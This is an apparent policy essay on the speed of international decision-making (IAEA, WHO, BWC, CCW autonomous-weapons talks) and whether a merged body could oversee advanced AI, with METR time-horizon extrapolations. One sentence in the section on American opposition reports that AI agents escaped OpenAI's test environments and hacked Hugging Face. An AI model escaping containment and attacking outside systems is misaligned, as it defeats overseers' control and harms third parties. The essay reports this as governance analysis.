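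Changing the IAEA's powers took longer than creating the agency. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a research centre that the IAEA already visited. Existing agreements mainly let inspectors check material that countries had declared. The agency began designing stronger measures in 1993, and in May 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. But the model binds a country only when it accepts its own version. Australia's version took effect within seven months of the board's approval, while the American one took more than 11 years, until January 2009. Iran signed its version in 2003 but has never ratified it.

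Treaty bodies differ most in how long they take to act on a case. The WHO's director-general can declare a health emergency without a vote of the member states. The declaration for COVID-19 came 30 days after the organisation learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The IAEA's board took three and a half years to report Iran to the Security Council after an opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. The board could legally have voted to do so sooner, but its members disagreed about whether to. Several European governments were negotiating with Iran and wanted to give the talks time.

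### Three decades of talks on checking the biological ban

The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), ran a huge illegal weapons programme after joining the treaty, as Russia admitted in 1992. In 1994 the treaty's members set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol, and the group began work in January 1995.

The group held 24 sessions. By 2001 its chairman had a compromise text that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspicious activity. It would also have created a new organisation to run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the text and the approach behind it. American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheater and could expose trade secrets and defensive research. Several other governments also disliked parts of the text.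 That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members had to suspend their five-yearly review conference for a year to keep it from failing.

The consensus rule allowed one government, the United States, to end six years of work. Without the rule, the other members could have adopted the protocol, but the American refusal would still have badly weakened the system, because the new inspectors would have had no access to the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

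Governments did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when the next working group began. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, followed its August 2026 session day by day in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By then the group had spent 50 working days on these subjects and had ten left. That is 12 working weeks in total, so most of the four years passed between meetings. Governments could meet more often, but some smaller delegations have only one person available. They told Guthrie that they could not follow the small groups that met in parallel that August.

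At the start of the August session, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked the full meeting to confirm passages that delegations had already accepted in informal talks. Some delegations then objected to those passages. He adjourned early and told delegations to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious. Work then sped up, and by the end of the week they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including passages agreed only informally. They formally adopted only a short record of the meeting.

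That percentage makes an agreement look closer than it is. Under the rules of the talks, countries can withdraw their consent to a paragraph if the whole report fails. The remaining text also contains the hardest disputes. Delegations disagree about restrictions on exports of biological equipment, whether verification measures could be legally binding, and whether the planned new bodies must also decide by consensus. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two objectors in recent sessions, but in August the United States also held out on several points, including whether donors such as the European Union may pay into a fund for poorer members. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a proposed mechanism for scientific advice has made the most progress.

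UNODA's calendar lists the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026. The group must then report to a review conference in 2027. Meyer warned that the report may need to contain measures ready for use that year, because otherwise governments might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to put them into effect. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, thought agreement was possible in December but said that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

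The treaty's members can meet faster over a specific accusation. In June 2022 Russia requested a formal meeting about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the members held it within three months, in August and September. The treaty had no inspectors to send, and the members could not agree on the facts or on any conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate, and in November the Council voted the request down.

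### A pandemic treaty that waits for its annex

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. To finish it, they postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries do not want to hand over virus samples and then get vaccines last, as many did during COVID-19. Countries with large drug industries want quick access to samples without heavy obligations on their companies.

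Negotiators had meant to finish the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2026. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a final text, although members spoke of significant progress, and they have three more rounds in early 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They now aim to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is settled (Deutschlandfunk, *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), and sixty must ratify it before it takes effect. Even if negotiators meet the new deadline, the first signature will come almost five and a half years after the decision to negotiate.

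The Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but negotiators have sought wide agreement because a country that loses a vote can decline to ratify. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations also saw no reason to rush in September, given the stakes. They were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover and who its expert advisers would report to. Hasty drafting on these points could do lasting damage because laboratories will not send samples under rules they do not trust.

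### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest case involving AI is the effort to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Not all of them use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes, but AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

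Progress was slow from the start. Governments set up a formal expert group that first met in 2017, and in 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. At the review conference in December 2021, Japan, the United States and others blocked any step towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). In 2023 the parties gave the experts three more years to work out what an agreement might contain, with ten meeting days a year. Stop Killer Robots criticised that allowance at the time in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

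According to a UN transcript, the experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that set out elements for a possible agreement but left its legal force undecided. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had welcomed the draft in August. It thought the draft captured much of what the governments had come to agree on but lacked several critical elements (ICRC, 2026).

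Seven countries, led by Brazil, wanted the review conference that November to open negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings early in the week were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Delegates then negotiated through the last night until after 4 a.m.

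On Saturday 21 November, the parties to UN talks on "killer robots" agreed to work on an instrument until 2028. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with a softer one. The experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, but the parties have made no commitments.

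Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. She stressed that a treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution a month earlier. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate".

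Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the objecting states want to keep their freedom to develop autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia also argued in earlier rounds that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. That law does apply, since a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from soldiers. But it does not define how much control a person must have over each attack, the question treaty supporters most want to settle.

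Nakamitsu has a point about the content of the mandate, because the parties had never before agreed to draw up an instrument, but the campaigners are right about how long the process takes. If the work ends in 2028 with a binding protocol, governments will have taken 14 years to write it and will still have to ratify it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took almost three years to enter into force.

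The laser protocol also shows that consensus can be quick. Experts began preparing it in 1994, and governments agreed on a ban in less than two years, before any army had made much use of the weapon. The main military powers were willing to give it up, and the United States had changed its own policy to oppose blinding lasers only weeks before the vote. The same treaty, with the same decision rule, has produced no ban on weapons that these powers expect to need. Advanced AI models are much more like those weapons, because governments see them as a source of military and economic power.

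Meyer, who leads Brazil's delegation in these talks and chairs the biological group, summed up the week by telling reporters, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

### How far AI could move in two years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed one measure of AI's pace, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This roughly 270-fold increase took three years, the same length as the mandate that the CCW's experts received in 2023.

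If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a mandate of T months. That factor depends heavily on d, and estimates of d differ. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. The table applies each estimate to the CCW's new two-year mandate, starting from a time horizon of 16 hours.

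| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth factor | 16 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 | About 170 hours, a month of full-time work |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 | 1,024 hours, about six months of work |
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 | About 4,700 hours, over two years of work |

Even at the slowest of these rates, models would progress from tasks that take two working days to tasks that take a month before the CCW's experts finish. Founding an institution could take longer. The IAEA took almost 44 months to go from proposal to legal existence, enough time for task length to double about 11 times if it doubled every four months.

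These are extrapolations, and the trend could slow if computing power or research talent runs short, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. The starting point is also uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and in May it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Models may have improved a good deal since then, but no one can say by how much on this scale.

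A time horizon also doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research engineering, and a model that can do a month of programming is not 11 times as dangerous as one that can do two days of it. Danger also depends on who can use the model, what its safeguards prevent and whether an attacker lacks the skill it supplies. A model with modest abilities could be dangerous if it solved the one step that had stopped people from making a pathogen. Rapid growth in time horizons mainly gives an overseer reason to expect its tests and safety rules to go out of date quickly.

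### When an advance in AI needs no new treaty decision

Many treaties set a goal and leave the technical details to others, and some prohibitions do not depend on technical details. Governments therefore do not always need to decide something new when AI advances, though the comparison between two-year mandates and four-month doublings assumes that they do. They would certainly fall behind if they had to amend a treaty for every generation of models.

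The BWC's 1972 ban has aged well because it covers biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. At the August session Meyer mentioned recent reports of AI systems designing viruses that do not exist in nature. The treaty already forbids using such a virus as a weapon, so governments do not have to amend the ban. They do lack a way to check compliance, as they did long before AI could design viruses.

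Staff can also set numbers that a treaty leaves open. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement requires timely detection if a country diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it does not define the term. The agency's staff, advised by outside experts, set the figure at 8 kilograms for plutonium and could revise it without a new treaty. The WHO's flu experts work on a much faster schedule because the virus changes so quickly. Twice a year they recommend which strains manufacturers should put in the next vaccine, and member states do not vote on the choice.

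The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The European Commission can change that number without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member governments may object. An international treaty could likewise require developers to test whether a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, but leave the choice of tests and passing scores to technical staff. They could then replace an outdated test within weeks when a stronger model appeared.

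Such a threshold saves time only if crossing it triggers action. Under the September 2026 call, crossing one might only lead to a meeting of states. If the states then had to negotiate a response by consensus, they would be in the same position as the CCW's parties in November. A treaty would work faster if it specified the response in advance, for example that a developer must delay release until independent evaluators have checked its safeguards.

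Staff cannot give themselves new powers, however. When the IAEA strengthened its inspections in the 1990s, existing agreements allowed only some of the changes. In 1995 its board let inspectors begin taking swabs at sites they already visited, to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Access to other places had to wait for the Additional Protocol and for each country's consent. AI overseers would face the same limit. If a treaty gave them access only to finished models, but the main danger turned out to arise while developers were training models and using them internally, they would need a new agreement to inspect companies at that stage.

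Governments may also refuse to delegate. The BWC's members have agreed on much of the proposed mechanism for scientific advice, which would report to them every year, but in August Meyer had to set aside some questions, including the role of consensus within it. If every government could veto the experts' findings, the mechanism would be little faster than the treaty. Experts who have the authority to update a number also do not always do so. Researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a country could build a nuclear weapon with far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the IAEA has kept the 8-kilogram figure.

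A lack of adequate tests may limit AI oversight more than a lack of authority does. METR is a small organisation that can revise its methods without any government's permission, yet its tasks are no longer long enough to measure the strongest models well. Longer tasks are expensive to build because skilled people must first complete them to establish how long they take. A 1,000-hour task would occupy one person for about six months, which is longer than a model's time horizon now takes to double.

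## Whether merging itself slows decisions

Talks on autonomous weapons have been slow without any merger, and a new treaty body that dealt only with AI could be just as slow. Consolidation is to blame for delay only if the merger itself adds something that slows decisions. For example, the merged body might inherit a bad decision rule or have more members than a separate AI body would. Its members might also refuse to agree on one hazard until they get their way on another.

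### Inherited rules and members

A merged institution could inherit a fast decision rule as easily as a slow one. If it adopted the BWC's consensus rule, any one government could stop nuclear decisions that the IAEA's board now takes by majority. If it adopted the IAEA's rule, biological decisions would become easier. The founding governments would probably have to choose the rule by consensus, and a government that expected to lose votes would demand a veto. A separate AI treaty would face the same demand, but only over AI. A full merger would also reopen negotiations over the existing majority rules for nuclear technology and health.

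Governments could avoid this by giving AI work to an existing agency, if its founding treaty covered the work. The WHO's constitution lets its Assembly make binding regulations on only five subjects, all concerned with health. Changing such a treaty can take decades. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board from 35 seats to 43. It takes effect only once two-thirds of members formally accept it, and by the mid-2020s too few had.

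A rule that allows voting makes little difference if nobody uses it. The conferences that review the Non-Proliferation Treaty may adopt a final document by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. In 2005, 2015 and 2022, the parties ended the conference without an agreed text on substance rather than vote on one.

A merged body would probably inherit nearly 190 members from its predecessors, while a separate AI treaty could start with a few dozen, such as the signatories of the September call. But a separate AI body inside the UN would be as large as the merged one. A large organisation can also let a small board decide, as the IAEA does. Small organisations can be slow too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, which has let Russia block most new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in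 2022.

Membership and voting rules therefore slow a merged body only in some designs. Merging is more closely tied to issue linkage, which makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another, because a single board with one budget and one agenda gives governments more to trade and more to block until they get concessions elsewhere. Even a body for AI alone might cover too much. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises such different problems in different fields that a single agency is unlikely to handle them all well.

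### The arithmetic of linkage

A deliberately simple model shows how linkage could cause delay. Suppose 190 states decide by consensus, and each has a 1 per cent chance of blocking a given proposal, independently of the others. The proposal passes only if nobody blocks it:

0.99^190 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent

Now suppose that members insist on adopting an AI rule, a nuclear rule and a biological rule together, and that blocking is also independent across the three. The chance that all three pass is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3 per cent. If members considered the rules separately, the chance that at least one passed would be 38 per cent.

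| States that must agree | One proposal passes | Three linked proposals pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20, close to the number behind the September call | 82% | 55% |
| 35, the size of the IAEA's board | 70% | 35% |
| 65, the size of the Conference on Disarmament | 52% | 14% |
| 190 | 15% | 0.3% |

Assuming that objections are independent distorts these figures. Governments often act in blocs. If the 190 states formed 20 blocs that each had a 1 per cent chance of blocking, a single proposal would pass 82 per cent of the time. Objections are also correlated across subjects. A government that dislikes international inspection in general may block all three proposals. If the same states always blocked all three or none, the package would pass 15 per cent of the time, as often as a single proposal. In this example, the effect of linkage therefore lies somewhere between no change and a fall in the chance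 of passage from 15 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

A government with a settled reason to object will object again next year, but the model also treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones, which implies that repeated attempts would eventually succeed.

Finally, the model assumes that every state has the same chance of blocking a proposal, whether or not the proposal is linked to others, but linkage can change that chance. A state with no objection to an AI rule might block it to win a concession on vaccines, or accept an AI rule it dislikes because the package includes vaccines. Considered separately, the three proposals produce an average of 0.44 adopted rules. A package produces more only if each state is less likely to block it than to block any single proposal.

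### Three decades without a treaty in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, is the standard example of the risks of linking issues in negotiations. It produced the chemical weapons treaty in 1992 and almost finished a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but India blocked the text. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Conference has not negotiated a treaty since.

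In August 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the Conference on Disarmament came close to starting negotiations on a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It set up a committee to negotiate the ban, but the committee lapsed within weeks, when the annual session ended, because the Conference has to agree on a new programme of work every year.

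For about the next ten years, members could not restart the talks because some of them insisted on negotiating other subjects too. China, with Russian support, wanted simultaneous negotiations on weapons in outer space, which the United States refused. Many countries without nuclear weapons wanted talks on nuclear disarmament. China dropped its demand for full negotiations on space in 2003, but members did not agree on a programme covering all these subjects until May 2009.

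Pakistan had joined that agreement but then refused to let the Conference carry it out. It has argued ever since that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock of material. Because this objection concerns only one subject, splitting the agenda would not remove it. Linkage explains roughly the first decade of the deadlock, and Pakistan's opposition under the consensus rule explains most of the rest.

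The Conference also shows how badly the model represents time. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking each proposal and the Conference considered one proposal a year, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion.

A merged body could avoid some of this delay. Its AI, nuclear and biological divisions could each adopt their own programme, as they would in an umbrella body, and each programme could continue until members voted to end it. No rule can stop a government from privately making its support for an AI test depend on an unrelated nuclear question. But governments can also do this across separate organisations, and separate programmes would at least let other work continue in the meantime.

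### When linkage makes a deal possible

*Negotiation Arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) analyses how adding issues or parties changes a negotiation. Adding an issue can destroy a possible agreement, but it can also create one if the parties care about different things. Suppose a rich country loses 2 points from a promise to share AI technology and gains 3 from pathogen inspections, while a poorer country gains 3 from the technology and loses 2 from the inspections. Each country would veto one of the proposals if they were negotiated separately, but accepting both would leave each country 1 point better off.

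Sebenius had worked on the law of the sea negotiations, which show how such a trade works. The conference began in December 1973 and treated its subjects as a single package. Coastal states gained control over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and naval powers gained free passage through straits that would otherwise have come under national control. Many coastal states would have had little reason to grant that passage without something in return.

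The package took more than eight years to negotiate. The Reagan administration refused to support it because one part of the draft entitled poorer countries to a share of the profits and technology from mining the deep seabed. The United States called for a vote, and in April 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. It entered into force in November 1994, after governments had rewritten the mining rules, and the United States has still not joined.

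The IAEA rests on a similar trade. Its Statute provides for both help with nuclear technology, which poorer countries want, and inspections, which mainly interest the nuclear powers. Countries could make such a trade over AI. According to EconoTimes, Zambia abstained in November 2026 on a UN draft about AI governance because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. A merged body could offer computing power, laboratory equipment and medical help in return for access to AI developers. One board could approve both halves of the deal on the same day, so neither side would have to trust the other to deliver later.

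Trade negotiators have benefited from being able to split up a package of proposals. World Trade Organization members began the Doha Round in 2001 on the principle that they would agree on everything or nothing. After years of deadlock, they separated out the rules on customs procedures and settled them in 2013. A merged body would also benefit from being able to combine proposals when members can trade concessions and split them when members cannot.

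### Majority votes on Iran and Syria

The IAEA's board usually works by consensus but votes when it has to. In September 2005 it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost the access it had given them.

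The board acted much faster in 2025. The agency's staff circulated a critical report on 31 May, and on 12 June the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding, and either could have stopped it if the board had required consensus.

In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, voted to give its staff the power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. A joint UN and OPCW team had done this work, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. Britain then proposed that the OPCW do it itself, and the proposal passed at a special session by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds needed. Russia argued that the decision went beyond the treaty and took over a task that belonged to the Security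 Council.

Syria refused to work with the new team, which relied on interviews, samples and satellite images. In April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. A majority had therefore created an investigative power that worked to some extent without the accused government's consent. Overseers of AI would find this harder to copy, because a developer can train a dangerous model without leaving much for an outsider to collect, whereas a chemical attack leaves victims and traces in the soil.

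### Faster ways to change a rule

Governments can also save time after they have agreed on a change. Some treaties have replaced ratification with something quicker.

Amendments to the 1960 safety treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. The IMO therefore adopted tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 treaty, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

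The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further by letting its parties tighten the limits on a chemical it already controls, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. This "adjustment" binds all parties six months after formal notice. But to add a new chemical, they must adopt an amendment and countries must ratify it. Governments first proposed covering hydrofluorocarbons in 2009, and the amendment to do so took effect in 2019.

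The chemical weapons treaty has lists, called schedules, of the substances that inspectors track most closely. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the treaty's members added the Novichok family to the strictest schedule. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997.

The WHO also uses tacit acceptance. Its Assembly amended the health regulations in June 2024, while negotiators were still working on the separate pandemic treaty. The table shows how long one change took under each procedure.

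| Change | Work began | Adopted | Took effect | Total | Who can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO security rules for ships and ports | November 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 32 months | Parties that object in time |
| Montreal Protocol, faster end to hydrochlorofluorocarbons | March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 | 14 months | No party |
| Novichok agents in the chemical schedules | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 20 months | No party |
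| WHO health regulations | November 2022 | June 2024 | September 2025 | 34 months | Members that reject in time |

If AI models' time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in even 14 months, so technical staff would still have to choose the tests themselves.

These procedures also speed up ratification more than they speed up agreement. Governments adopted the changes on ozone, Novichok and health regulations by consensus, although each treaty allowed a vote. The possibility of losing a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to settle, but that is hard to prove.

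A powerful government can still stop a change before the quick stage begins. In April 2025 IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve draft rules that would charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. When members met in October to adopt the rules, they voted 57 to 49 to put the decision off for a year.

A merger could speed up decisions or slow them down. If governments gave a merged body an adjustment clause for all three hazards, AI and biological rules would change faster than rules do under most existing arms treaties. But governments could write the same clause into a separate AI treaty, so this benefit doesn't depend on a merger.

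### The UN vote of November 2026

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted without a vote the resolution that set up the UN's AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to a voting record from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

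On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee approved the Russian draft on support for both bodies by only 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions according to Russian reports and 47 according to the UN's release. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, according to 72news.ru. It calls for wider access to AI in developing countries and opposes control of the technology by a small group of states and companies, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The draft does not cover military uses.

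The opponents gave different reasons. As EconoTimes reports from the UN release, the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote proved the text lacked consensus.

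The vote is a poor measure of support for international oversight of AI. Norway had co-sponsored the September call for a possible new institution but voted against the Russian draft. Canada, Australia and the president of the European Commission had signed the same call. China and India had not signed it but voted for the draft. Many governments were probably judging Russia's authorship and the procedure as much as a role for the UN.

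The draft passed because it needed only a simple majority. Consensus would have stopped it, and so would a two-thirds rule, because only 58 per cent of the yes and no votes were in favour. But the countries against it included many of the richest donors and the United States, which has most of the leading developers. The draft creates no binding duties, so these countries can ignore it with little consequence. If it had ordered developers to open their models to inspectors, the majority would have had no way to make American companies obey.

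### Rules that the United States rejects

The United States has consistently opposed global governance of AI for more than a year. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. On 23 September 2026 he told the Security Council, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

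The objection extends to resolutions that only call for talks. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI that authorised a three-day meeting, although it had supported a similar resolution the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States feared a step towards a global governance regime.

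China's ambassador took a different position at the same Security Council meeting, saying that AI should not become a game for rich countries and people, and that technology companies should accept regulation by law (RTT News, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, 2026). China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). But its general support for the UN does not show whether it would admit inspectors to its own developers.

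Subjects that combine two hazards can attract opposition from the states that matter for both. According to the United Nations, a General Assembly committee voted 118 to 9 in 2025, with 44 abstentions, to approve a text about the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, which together have most of the world's nuclear weapons.

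The 2017 nuclear ban treaty shows what can happen when governments outvote the countries they most need to restrain. They negotiated it in four weeks of meetings and adopted it by 122 votes to 1. The talks were quick because the nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed away, and none of them has joined the treaty since.

A rule can influence countries that reject it. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, yet its forces hardly used the banned weapons for decades afterwards. The nuclear test ban is not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including India and the United States, have not done so. Its monitoring stations work nonetheless and have detected North Korea's tests. But landmines mattered little to American military power, whereas governments regard advanced AI as central to their power. Seismologists can also detect a large explosion from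 another continent, but they cannot detect the training of a dangerous model.

Other countries could enforce a rule through trade by barring the sale of models that had not passed an agreed test. American companies that wanted those customers would have to comply, whatever their own government thought. The Trump administration is trying to use markets for the opposite purpose. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the administration's aim as setting standards in practice by spreading American technology abroad. A small country that refused an untested American model might have to do without it.

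Control over sales would also miss models that a company uses only internally. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of OpenAI's test environments. A ban on selling untested models in France or Brazil would not have prevented that attack. Overseers would have needed access to the company during testing, and only its home government could have compelled that access.

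The IMO's tonnage rule gives extra weight to the states with the largest fleets. An AI treaty could adopt a similar compromise based on computing power. But the United States probably has more than half of the world's computing power for AI, so the formula would give it a veto and control over how quickly rules were adopted. Those rules would, however, be more likely to reach the companies that matter.

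For now the United States prefers arrangements with few participants. The same month it rejected a global regulator, it reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The deal required no vote, joint budget or institution, and the two governments control most of what an AI inspector would want to see.

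## Resistance from the IAEA, the WHO and members of the biological weapons treaty

Even a merger that the United States and China supported would need the cooperation of the organisations it replaced. Turf resistance is an effort by an organisation's leaders to protect its mandate, money and independence from a reform. Opposition from member states can look the same but often has other causes, such as the loss of a veto or a larger bill. The distinction matters because governments can overrule a director who opposes a merger, but no director can ratify a treaty for governments that oppose it.

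### What the leaders of an agency protect

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that officials often care more about autonomy than about bigger budgets, which some economists have assumed are their main goal. He used "autonomy" to mean having a task that no rival shares and the freedom to do it in their own way. On his account, agency heads fight for work at the centre of their mission but avoid unfamiliar work that would bring new critics or divide their staff. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of most drug cases for decades, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents, even though such cases could have justified a larger budget.

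If James Q. Wilson is right that agency leaders tend to value independence more than larger budgets, the leaders of the IAEA and the WHO would defend nuclear inspection and outbreak response, and they might turn down AI work even if it came with new money. A government that offered them a larger budget might therefore fail to persuade them to merge.

Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) describes a less visible kind of influence. The staff of existing international organisations often help governments design new ones, and the bodies they help design tend to leave governments with less control. Officials who dislike a merger can therefore help write its terms instead of trying to stop it, and ask for separate budgets and a strong head for their own division.

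The UN's AI bodies partly fit Johnson's account. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory group on AI in 2023. The group proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in 2024, and governments created both the next year. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council to use them to agree on common standards for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He cited nuclear energy as an industry that had earned trust by accepting accountability, but he did not suggest giving the nuclear agency oversight of AI.

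An objection that protects an agency's independence may also be correct. If the IAEA's lawyers warn that a merger would let countries reopen their inspection agreements, one test is whether people who would lose nothing in the merger give the same warning. Another is to rewrite the proposal so that the agreements stay in force. If the lawyers then drop the objection, they were probably defending the inspections. If they find a new objection to every draft, they are more likely to be defending the agency. Neither test is conclusive, because outsiders can share an agency's blind spots and a complicated merger can have several real faults.

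### How officials can slow a merger

Governments usually depend on an agency's own staff to estimate what a merger would cost and what might go wrong, so officials can influence the decision through their expertise. Governing boards can also order competing estimates. The boards of UN Women and the UN population fund, UNFPA, commissioned a report from consultants in 2026 after Guterres proposed merging the two bodies. *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* (Cullinan, 2026) says the consultants found that the two could save a significant amount by working together more closely without merging. Member states sit on these boards, so staff resistance alone does not explain the report.

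Officials can also resist a reform by waiting for its sponsor to leave. Diplomats change posts every few years, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. In June 2025 the board of UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV, decided to review the programme's structure by June 2027. This was not a response to Guterres's proposal to close UNAIDS, which came later, but it would have put the main decision after his departure.

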